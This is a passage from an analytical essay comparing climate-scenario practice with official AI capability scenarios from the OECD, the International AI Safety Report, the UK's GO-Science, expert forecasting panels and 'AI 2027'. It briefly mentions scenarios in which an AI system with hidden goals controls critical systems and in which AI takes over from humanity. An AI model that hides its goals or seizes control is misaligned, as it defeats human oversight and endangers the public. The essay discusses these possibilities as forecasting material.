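McSweeney and colleagues published their correction three days later, writing that the IPCC had not designed the new scenarios, decided to retire the old one or called any scenario wrong. The IPCC confirmed this in a statement. FactCheck.org made the same corrections and asked the White House whether Trump had meant the IPCC and whether he thought climate change was a serious problem. A spokeswoman replied that activists "continue to be 'Wrong! Wrong! Wrong!'" and that the president was right.

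Both corrections also rely on the point that scenarios are not predictions and so cannot turn out wrong in the way Trump suggested. This defends Riahi and colleagues well, but it is a poor defence of the many papers and news reports that called RCP8.5 "business as usual". McSweeney and colleagues acknowledge that some papers used the label, and quote van Vuuren calling it incorrect.

### What the retirement changes in an assessment

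Trump's inference fails because most findings in a climate assessment do not depend on how likely RCP8.5 is. Measurements of past warming use no scenario. Estimates of damage at a given temperature use scenarios only to reach that temperature in a model. Suppose a study finds that a region loses 5 per cent of its harvest for each degree of warming and, using SSP5-8.5, projects a loss of 23.5 per cent by 2100. If the world follows the Medium scenario instead, the projected loss is 14.5 per cent. The size and date of the headline figure have to change, but the estimated loss per degree stays the same.

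Some results need revision beyond their headlines, especially estimates of the benefits of climate policy that use RCP8.5 as the baseline. A city that built its sea wall for the warming projected for 2100 under RCP8.5 may have spent too much, or may have bought protection it will need later. Pielke thinks researchers should carefully reconsider tens of thousands of studies. He does not share the president's conclusion, and writes that the new scenarios do not change the "huge magnitude" of the task of decarbonising the economy.

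The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5* correctly criticizes experts for presenting that pathway as the likely result of doing nothing. But it also claims that the pathway "propped up" the whole idea of a climate crisis and misinformed costly regulations. It doesn't name any regulations that would fail a cost-benefit test at 3°C of warming, which it would need to do to support that claim.

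High temperatures also remain possible with lower emissions. Hausfather calculates that the chance of exceeding 4°C under the Medium scenario is about 3 per cent by 2100 and 25 per cent by 2150. Under the High scenario, it is about 60 per cent by 2150. The World Climate Research Programme warns that warming under the highest new scenario could pass 4°C this century. The IPCC's 2022 volume on impacts also raised its assessment of the risks at any given level of warming, because damage appears at lower temperatures than researchers once expected.

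Another problem with using the retirement of RCP8.5 as a reason to abandon climate policy is that Van Vuuren and colleagues ruled out the old high emissions partly because governments had adopted such policies. Hausfather and colleagues point out that the Trump administration supports repealing them, restricting new clean energy and keeping coal plants open, which is roughly the world that the High scenario describes. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program had called this kind of argument against climate policy contradictory in 2007.

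### The continuing demand for probabilities

People began to pick a likely case from the new set almost at once. Van Vuuren told FactCheck.org that the world was approximately following the medium scenario, although his own paper warns against calling it the most likely. Pielke proposed treating the range from Medium-to-Low to Medium as the equivalent of a baseline, partly because other projections of current policy lie below Medium. Both judgements are reasonable, and they show that even a lead author and a leading critic find it hard to discuss the scenarios without some view of which is more likely.

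Financial institutions have a more pressing need for probabilities. More than 140 central banks and supervisors belong to a network whose climate scenarios come largely from the same modelling teams, and banks use these scenarios to test whether they could withstand climate-related losses. These tests can work without probabilities, because the regulator only has to ask whether the bank would survive. But pricing a loan or a thirty-year bond requires them. If a flood-prone port would default under High but not under Medium, the interest rate a lender should charge depends on how likely High is.

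In 2025 the EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, published a method for assigning probabilities to climate scenarios. Investors who use such a method must still rely on someone's judgement about future policy. Schneider expected this in 2001, when he asked the scenario authors to supply the probabilities themselves.

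## Official AI capability scenarios, 2024 to 2026

Like the SRES team, officials who publish AI scenarios have chosen not to give them probabilities, although they look about four years ahead instead of a century. In February 2026 the OECD published four scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments requested at a 2023 summit, included them in its new edition, also without probabilities. The UK government published five scenarios of its own in June. Other forecasters do make numerical predictions about AI's progress. By December 2026, events had already made some of the official scenarios out of date.

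### The OECD's four scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence up to October 2025, including interviews with nine researchers. It is an OECD working paper and does not represent the organisation's official views.

In the lowest scenario, "Progress Stalls", the best AI systems of mid-2030 are much like those of 2025. They handle short, clearly defined tasks and some university-level mathematics, but they sometimes make things up and need a person to give detailed instructions and check the results. In "Progress Slows", the systems are useful assistants, and in "Progress Continues", they can finish projects that would take a person about a month. In the highest scenario, "Progress Accelerates", AI systems match people in most or all cognitive abilities. They pursue broad goals on their own and learn as they work, though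 robots still mostly perform worse than human workers.

Hobbs and colleagues list evidence for and against each scenario. A stall is possible because developers have relied on training ever larger models, and the gains from this may be shrinking. Users did not prefer GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, to a version of GPT-4o that cost a fifteenth as much per word of output. A newer method trains models to reason step by step on problems with checkable answers, but the skill may not carry over from mathematics and code to other work. But the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, so some progress is likely even if larger models bring little improvement.

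The case for acceleration depends heavily on whether AI can speed up AI research, and trial results conflict. In one set of trials, software developers with AI assistants completed tasks at a 26 per cent higher rate. In another, experienced developers took about 20 per cent longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. Physical limits seem less of an obstacle before 2030. By then a developer could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, which might draw 6 gigawatts of electricity, compared with average US consumption of 477 gigawatts.

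### How long is a month?

To make the scenarios concrete, Hobbs and colleagues used a measure developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. For software tasks, this length had been doubling about every seven months. Each scenario makes a different assumption about how this length will change.

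| Scenario | Assumption | Software tasks, mid-2030 | Tasks using a computer's screen and programs, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Task length stops at twice its 2025 level | 4 hours | 3 minutes |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days | 3 hours |
| Progress Continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Over 1 month |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |

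The 24-day figure for software counts 24-hour days. The extrapolation starts at 137 minutes and reaches 35,072 minutes after eight doublings, which take 56 months. That is 73 eight-hour working days, or about three and a half months of full-time work. Hobbs and colleagues also stop extrapolating at 43,830 minutes, which they call roughly one month but which would keep a full-time employee busy for more than four. The description of "Progress Continues" mentions tasks that take a person about a month, and most readers will assume that this means a working month.

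The date of the highest scenario depends on how much less time each doubling takes than the last, which nobody has measured. Hobbs and colleagues assume 10 per cent, a figure they call "relatively arbitrary". At 30 per cent the scenario would arrive in 2027, at 3 per cent in 2034, and with no speed-up in 2037.

### What the OECD paper reveals about likelihood

Hobbs and colleagues give uncertainty as their reason for not assigning probabilities, much as the SRES team did. They kept all four scenarios because the evidence was "insufficient to discount" any of them. A scenario with a 2 per cent chance could meet this low standard as easily as one with a 50 per cent chance.

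The paper contains some information about likelihood, but it is easy to miss. When Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected of AI in 2030, the answers matched "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues". Some of the experts also thought it plausible that progress would stall, and some thought it plausible that AI would surpass people at almost everything. The executive summary reports only that the experts agreed no scenario could be ruled out. A handful of interviews can't support percentages, but it would have been useful for the summary to tell policymakers that the experts expected one of the middle two scenarios.

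Policymakers are instead told to consider the full range. The OECD's web page for the paper describes the scenarios as "a baseline for analysing future developments". The phrase presumably means a common starting point, but four scenarios that run from a plateau to human parity cannot serve as a single baseline. For anyone who needs one, "Progress Continues" is the obvious candidate because its name suggests that things go on as they are. The scenarios are also not baselines in the climate sense, because Hobbs and colleagues allow for government policy as one possible cause of each, including the plateau. An analyst therefore cannot use any of them to measure what a new policy would achieve.

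### The scenarios in the International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contains shorter versions of the four scenarios, without the table of task lengths. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It will therefore reach many people who don't read the OECD paper.

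The report's evidence on the limits of progress is mostly about inputs. Computing power for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and Bengio and colleagues think this could continue until around 2030 if investors keep funding it. A single training run already costs about $500 million, and the next generation could cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If the money ran out, progress would depend much more on better algorithms. It is unclear how much computing power could grow by 2030, because the chapter's summary gives a 125-fold increase (three years of fivefold growth) and the main text gives about 3,000-fold (five years).

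Bengio and colleagues also extrapolate METR's trend themselves and conclude that, if the current rate continues, AI will be able to complete software tasks that take "multiple days" by 2030. In the "Progress Continues" scenario a few pages later, AI completes tasks that take a month. Both figures are based on the same seven-month doubling time. The first is lower mainly because it requires an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50 per cent, but a reader could easily mistake them for different forecasts.

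Bengio and colleagues write that there is "little expert consensus" about which path is most likely. They worry that governments could underestimate new capabilities or overreact to advances with little practical effect, and they call contingency planning across several scenarios essential. They also recommend watching for evidence, such as how well AI performs on real work and how fast algorithms improve. This is sensible advice for a government that can change course quickly, but it is less helpful to one that has to decide now whether to build a power station or redesign a school curriculum.

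The report's executive summary reduces the four scenarios to three by merging the two lower ones, so that progress could "slow or plateau", continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page that summarises the report, repeats these three possibilities but leaves out the remark about the lack of consensus. The merger puts the continuation of current trends in the middle, whereas the SRES team had deliberately avoided a middle scenario.

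### Five futures for the UK

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the UK government, published *AI Scenarios 2030* in 2026. The report's five scenarios cover AI capability, access to AI, jobs, security and international relations, but they include only three capability trajectories.

| Trajectory | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Organisations use AI cautiously and few workers lose their jobs |
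| | Open Frontier | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best, and misuse spreads |
| AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | The economy booms and people still supervise most work |
| | Transformation Economy | Unemployment reaches recession levels and profits go abroad |
| AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Countries race for advantage, and an AI system with hidden goals controls critical systems |

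Even in the lowest trajectory, progress slows only after 2028. By 2030, AI writes nearly all computer code and completes tasks of several days in fields where a computer can check the answer. It still needs occasional human help, struggles with open-ended work and produces few new insights. This trajectory is closer to the OECD's "Progress Slows" than to the OECD's lowest scenario. In the highest trajectory, Take-Off, AI compresses decades of scientific progress into years from 2029 onwards.

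GO-Science bases these limits on research, workshops and peer review. A shortage of computing power or good data could slow progress, and developers may run out of public human-written text before 2030. Automated AI research could speed progress up. METR's measure rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. Yet an annex to the same report gives the doubling time as approximately seven months, at which rate 4 minutes would have grown to only about 40. A department that planned with the slower rate would greatly underestimate the growth shown in the report's own data. GO-Science cautions that the measure covers a narrow kind of task and allows for frequent failure.

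The three sets of scenarios are also not fully independent. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Hobbs later advised GO-Science. All three sets describe a similar range, but this is therefore weak evidence that the range is right.

### Likelihood "outside the scope"

GO-Science says the likelihood of each scenario is "outside the scope" of its report. It argues that under deep uncertainty even the range of possibilities is unknown, and that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can remove the uncertainty. It also warns that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will combine parts of several. This overlap is a good reason not to give the five scenarios percentages that add up to 100. It is less of a problem for the three capability trajectories, which are much easier to tell apart. GO-Science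 lists these separately for readers who want to use them alone.

The report still contains judgements of likelihood. GO-Science expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI towards 2030, whereas in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at that level. It expects AI to become the main source of the UK's productivity growth, whereas in Slow Burn the economic benefit is minimal. Its first key finding is that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", which rules out the OECD's lowest scenario. These forecasts may all be reasonable, but they imply that some of the scenarios are less likely than others.

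GO-Science left UK government policy out of the scenarios so that departments could test policies against them. The SRES scenarios had a similar rule, and it was about as hard to keep here as it had been with B1. In Augmented Growth, for example, allies including the "Five Eyes" countries agree on safety standards for the most capable systems. The UK is one of the Five Eyes, so it must have adopted a policy.

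The report suggests three exercises. A department can choose a future it wants and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. It can test a policy against all five scenarios to find where the policy fails. Or it can imagine a shock, such as a safety check that stops working, and ask whether this would make some scenarios more likely. The last exercise requires officials to judge the likelihoods that GO-Science declined to estimate.

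In a case study in the report, the Department of Health and Social Care used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and treated high AI capability as a "baseline assumption". It reasoned that the question for health policy was how the country would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. Dropping the slower scenarios makes sense if the aim is to find out what might overwhelm a hospital, but it would be a mistake in a business case for new software, because the software could lose money if AI improved slowly.

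GO-Science uses "baseline" to mean the whole set of five scenarios, whereas the department uses it in the health case to mean an assumption that excludes two of them. The foreword to the GO-Science report expresses the hope that the scenarios will become a "shared baseline" for government thinking, and a later passage calls them a "common baseline" from which departments can develop their own.

### What changed from the 2024 edition

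GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) began as preparation for the 2023 summit that led to the International AI Safety Report. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts and identified five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team eliminated the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative. As with RCP8.5, the scenarios were selected more for useful contrast than for likelihood.

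In the lowest scenario, "AI Disappoints", AI has improved somewhat since the early 2020s but more slowly than many people expected, and investors are looking for the next big thing. In the most advanced, "AI on a Knife Edge", one system may have become so capable that nobody can evaluate it across all its uses. GO-Science included no largely favourable future, so that policymakers would have problems to solve in every scenario. All five scenarios assume that the UK government does nothing new, but GO-Science called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030, so none of them could be a forecast.

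GO-Science warned that parts of the scenario set might soon become dated, but did not publish it until April 2025, 15 months after the date on its cover. The new edition replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn" because AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". It also added "Augmented Growth" to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

The least visible change is to the capability scale. The earlier "AI Wild West" scenario scored 3 out of 5 for capability, while its successor, Open Frontier, scores 1, and GO-Science now regards that future as a slowdown. GO-Science measures capability relative to what AI can already do, and even a score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026. A lower score in the new edition can therefore describe more capable AI than a higher score in the old one, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

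### Which scenarios events have overtaken

The OECD's lowest scenario, "Progress Stalls", was already out of date when it was published in February 2026. In that scenario, AI can complete 4-hour software tasks in mid-2030, but GO-Science quotes a figure of 12 hours from the same month the paper came out. A plateau is still possible. The OECD paper mentions that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stop improving, but it would stop at a much higher level than in "Progress Stalls".

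AI is also on course to overtake "Progress Slows" before 2030. The scenario's figure for that year is 2 days, which the OECD counts as 48 hours, two doublings above 12 hours. AI would reach it in April 2027 at seven months per doubling, and would have reached it in August 2026 at the average pace since March 2024. The scenario also gives AI researcher-level reasoning in mathematics by 2030. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject.

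Progress in mathematics has also exceeded the lower UK trajectory, in which AI in 2030 remains "limited at producing novel insights". Four months after GO-Science published that trajectory, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (Anthropic, October 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers. An Anthropic model found the core algorithm with no human input. The middle trajectory is the only one in which GO-Science mentions mathematics as a field where AI far outperforms experts.

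The middle trajectory also includes AI that can do most of a remote employee's work, which has not arrived. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of changes to its code still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In December 2026, AI was therefore well past the lower trajectory in some fields and still within it in others.

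This unevenness is hard to represent in scenarios that place AI on a single scale. The OECD's four main scenarios assume that the relative pace of progress across abilities stays roughly as it was, although Hobbs and colleagues add variants such as AI that excels at digital tasks but remains poor at physical ones. Slow Burn and Open Frontier need new descriptions of what AI can do, but their accounts of cautious employers and freely available models could still come true because neither depends on whether AI can prove theorems. The highest scenarios in both sets still describe more advanced AI than exists so far.

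### An expert panel's percentages

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts questions to the same people repeatedly. For one round in August and September 2025, LEAP (2025) lists 277 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy research, 58 "superforecasters", who have strong records in predicting events, and 1,022 members of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that repeated questions may help separate real changes of mind from noise. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in one published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023.

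The panel's best-known result concerns three scenarios for 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 per cent chance.

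*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the institute asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each scenario was. Suppose every expert is certain that 23 panellists in 100 will choose "rapid", 28 "slow" and 49 "moderate". The average answer for "rapid" is then 23 per cent, even though every expert is sure that most of the panel will choose something else. The average is also 23 per cent if every expert instead sees a 23 per cent chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid", so readers cannot use the published figure to tell these cases apart.

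The institute corrected its wording. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new version, in which the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario and 28 per cent the slow one. By then, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight* had presented the 23 per cent as the odds that technology leaders were right about their timetable. Because panellists choose the best match, a complete stall would also count as "slow", and AI far beyond the rapid scenario would count as "rapid".

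The panel's other forecasts are easier to interpret. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a $1 million prize. The forecast event happened about a year later. Experts who saw a 40 per cent chance of it not happening within fifteen years had evidently underestimated the pace, although the outcome alone does not make a 60 per cent forecast wrong.

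Another of the institute's forecasts went out of date just as quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that its experts gave even odds that AI would answer 75 per cent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the test's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" Adding probabilities does not stop a forecast from going out of date, but it does make the error easier to measure. Nobody can measure how wrong the OECD was about a stall, because it did not say how likely one was.

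Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A single average hides both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) covers a later round of the panel, in which participants forecast when the rapid scenario would arrive and how METR's measure would change.

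### Do the forecasts describe the same event?

The International AI Safety Report assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, but it prints other probabilities close to them. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 per cent among experts on AI and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Both groups were small. METR (2025), which ran the pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. With eight answers, the median lies halfway between the fourth and the fifth, so one person changing their answer can noticeably move it.

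The forecasters estimated a 20 per cent chance that the speed of progress would triple. That is not the probability of "Progress Accelerates", which describes a level of ability in 2030. AI could reach that level with a smaller speed-up. Progress could also triple in speed for two years, but a shortage of electricity could then slow it before AI reached that level.

The AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario "AI 2027", gives much higher figures. Its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, but Google DeepMind's report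 the month before had found no significant speed-up in its own progress.

| Source | Event | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wladawsky-Berger, quoting LEAP, 2025 | Panellists choose "rapid" as the best match | End of 2030 | 23% of panellists |
| Bengio and colleagues, superforecasters in a pilot | Six years of progress happen in two | Next few years | 8% |
| Bengio and colleagues, AI experts in the same pilot | Six years of progress happen in two | Next few years | 20% |
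| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35 to 65% |

The figures range from 8 to 65 per cent, partly because the questions differed. One figure is a share of votes, two concern the speed of progress and one concerns an outcome. The panel answered in 2025, before AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis or METR's measure had reached 12 hours, so its members might well answer differently now.

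Some real disagreement probably remains. The later deadline should have the higher probability, because anything that happens before 2028 has also happened by the end of 2030. Yet the AI Futures Project gives its event at least a 35 per cent chance of happening before 2028, even though that event is in some ways harder to achieve than the rapid scenario.

The AI Futures Project's event is closest to GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and which GO-Science dates from 2029 onwards. If the AI Futures Project is right, there is a substantial chance that this scenario, the most extreme official UK one, will arrive at least a year early. If it does, a department that tested its plans against all five scenarios would have prepared for the event but expected it later.

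## What the climate experience implies for AI assessments

AI scenarios resemble climate scenarios partly because some of their writers have copied the method. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, completed five scenarios for advanced AI in April 2025. It lists the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, the storylines behind recent climate scenarios, among the examples it followed. It attributes the pathways to the IPCC, but the IPCC left scenario writing to independent researchers in 2006. Some newspapers made a similar mistake about RCP8.5 in 2026. Climate researchers learned over two decades how readers use a set of scenarios, and AI scenario writers are now learning this from their own experience.

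### What the scenario writers borrowed

The centre followed the climate pathways in starting with a list of driving forces and setting a technology within wider trends such as inequality and the capacity of governments. It began with 25 factors and kept nine, including whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Each factor is a yes-or-no question, so the nine give 512 combinations. The centre discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into what became five scenarios with two endings each.

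The centre used all three grounds for discarding futures, so a future's absence from the set doesn't mean it is improbable. The centre left out the possibility that anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Someone who counted the remaining futures could easily overestimate the danger of open models.

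The centre considered giving its scenarios likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it, rather than about which was more probable. The SRES team had other reasons, mainly unpredictability and disagreement. Schneider's objection applies to the centre's reason too, since a minister who has thought carefully about all five futures still has to divide one budget among them.

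The centre's appendix contains some evidence about likelihood that few ministers will find. For 2025, the first year covered, the centre's fastest scenario matched what a typical forecaster expected. It assumed a score of 1.21 on RE-Bench, a METR test that sets AI systems seven machine-learning research tasks and gives a score of 1 for matching a strong reference solution. The median prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was also 1.21.

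Some resemblances between AI and climate scenarios come from sources other than climate work. GO-Science credits a UK government handbook, the *Futures Toolkit*, and a technique for combining uncertainties called general morphological analysis. The Centre for Future Generations used the same technique and took the UK's first set of scenarios as support for that choice.

### The reception of "AI 2027"

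The AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" is probably the most widely read AI scenario. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose systems automate programming and then AI research during 2027. In one ending AI takes over from humanity by 2030, and in the other people slow AI development in time to prevent this. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, about a million people visited the web page in the first few weeks, and video versions have had millions of views.

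RCP8.5's developers meant it as a high case, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) calls its story a "best guess" and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", while also describing the story as one of many possible futures. Its website describes it as "a research-backed AI scenario forecast". By the definitions used in climate work, it is a forecast in the form of a scenario, so readers had some reason to take it for a prediction.

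They did misjudge how confident the prediction was. The prediction's modal year, the single most likely one, was 2027, but a modal year can still be improbable. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5 per cent chance of happening in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 16 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. Her modal year is 2027, but she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the event won't happen that year. Her median, the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, falls in 2029.

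Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 before *AI 2027* was published, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, so both were later than the year in the title. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really thought events would move this fast. It explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying.

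Few of the million visitors probably read that post. When the authors published new forecasts around the end of 2025, newspapers reported the change as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opens by reporting that a leading expert has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several such articles and their errors. Some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. One headline gave 2027 as the year AI would end humanity, although the takeover in the AI 2027 scenario happens in 2030.

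Several articles also compared the old modal year with a newer figure of a different kind. If the imaginary forecaster shifts all her probabilities one year later, her modal year moves from 2027 to 2028 and her median from 2029 to 2030. A journalist who compares the old mode with the new median will report a three-year delay, although the forecast moved by only one year. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

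The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, because it had not reported its old medians "very prominently". It added a note about the modal year to the scenario's web page in November 2025, almost eight months after publication. As with RCP8.5, the qualification had existed from the start, but where most readers would not look. The Independent, one of the newspapers on the list, even quoted Kokotajlo saying that his team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published".

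### Early verdicts on fast progress

Other readers concluded that the whole idea of rapid progress had failed. In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his argument. The narratives had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which one model improved itself and left the others far behind. Sacks wrote that the leading models instead scored about the same, kept overtaking each other and were starting to specialise. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) includes his caveat that the race was highly dynamic, "so this could change".

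Sacks was criticising a whole family of stories, and his evidence may count against some of them. It is weak evidence against "AI 2027", in which the take-off comes in 2027 and OpenBrain's rivals are only three to nine months behind. Sacks observed that people still had to prompt AI models heavily and check their output. "AI 2027" also describes the agents of mid-2025 as impressive in theory but "in practice unreliable". In August 2025 the world looked much as the scenario had described it.

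Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about AI, had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". When Kokotajlo pushed his forecast back, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its "entire national policy" around a badly founded idea and that much of that policy needed rethinking. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser, was angry at having been misled.

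Marcus had earlier argued that the future was very unlikely to go exactly as the scenario described. This is true of any detailed story. If a scenario contains twenty events, each with a 90 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all of them happen is only 12 per cent. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said that working through a specific case is useful even if it is improbable. The broad outcome may be much more likely than the exact scenario, because many other stories could also lead to it.

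Marcus's claim about national policy is harder to accept. Vice President Vance had mentioned the scenario, but Marcus names no decision that depended on it. Months earlier, the president's AI adviser had publicly rejected the idea of a rapid take-off. Marcus judges a whole field of policy by the problems of one scenario, as Trump did in his post about RCP8.5.

The evidence then shifted twice within a year. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace their scenario predicted. By July new data had raised this to about 75 per cent. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures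 that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario had predicted for five months later.

This doesn't prove the scenario right. No overall figure from 1.3 to 3 would have surprised METR, and the estimate covers only one company. But "AI 2027" could be behind on some measures and ahead on another, and the year in its title had not yet begun in December 2026.

### Taking capability and its bottlenecks seriously

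Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject both the belief that superintelligence will remake society by itself and the wish to fit AI into institutions as they are. They sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's potential to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics take only the potential seriously, while people who mainly want to protect existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and have founded a research organisation, STABL, to work from that position.

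Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts expect AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Sceptics reply that clinical trials, which take years, cause the delay, and they usually take the argument no further. Kapoor and colleagues think clinical trials are the right place to start, and that the next question is whether trials could become faster without becoming less safe.

For a reader of official scenarios, this means separating what AI can do from its effects, much as climate researchers separate emissions from warming and warming from damage. A health department could expect the AI systems in GO-Science's Take-Off scenario and still doubt that its hospitals would see the scenario's scientific breakthroughs by 2030. The obstacles delay some effects more than others, because a new drug must pass a trial before it reaches patients but a criminal with a powerful hacking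 tool needs nobody's approval. This is one reason to agree with Kapoor and colleagues that societies should invest more in resilience.

Kapoor and colleagues also test the fast scenario instead of assuming or dismissing it. In their first trials of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models, so they may be among the first to find out if their view needs to change.

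### A precaution at two prices

Suppose a government department can spend £10 million on manual back-ups for its computer systems. The back-ups prevent a loss of £100 million if AI progress accelerates by 2030, and are useless otherwise. As with the town's storm drains, they are worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 10 per cent.

The department can't find that chance in the official scenarios, so an official treats the scenarios as equally likely. The OECD has four, one of which is an acceleration, so the chance is 25 per cent. GO-Science has five scenarios in three capability trajectories, with one acceleration in each list, so the chance is 20 per cent if the official counts scenarios and 33 per cent if the official counts trajectories. The International AI Safety Report uses the OECD's four scenarios, but its executive summary merges them into three. The official then repeats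 the calculation for a better back-up system that costs £30 million and is worth buying if the chance is above 30 per cent.

| What gets equal weight | Chance of acceleration | Average saving (£ million) | Buy at £10 million? | Buy at £30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD's four scenarios | 25% | 25 | Yes | No |
| The same scenarios, merged into three | 33% | 33 | Yes | Yes |
| UK's five scenarios | 20% | 20 | Yes | No |
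| UK's three trajectories | 33% | 33 | Yes | Yes |

At £30 million, the decision depends on whether the official has read the OECD paper or a summary of the same scenarios, and on which table of the UK report the official uses, even though nothing about AI differs between the rows. Even the two lists of three scenarios do not give estimates of the same chance, because AI matches people in the OECD's top scenario and beats experts in the UK's.

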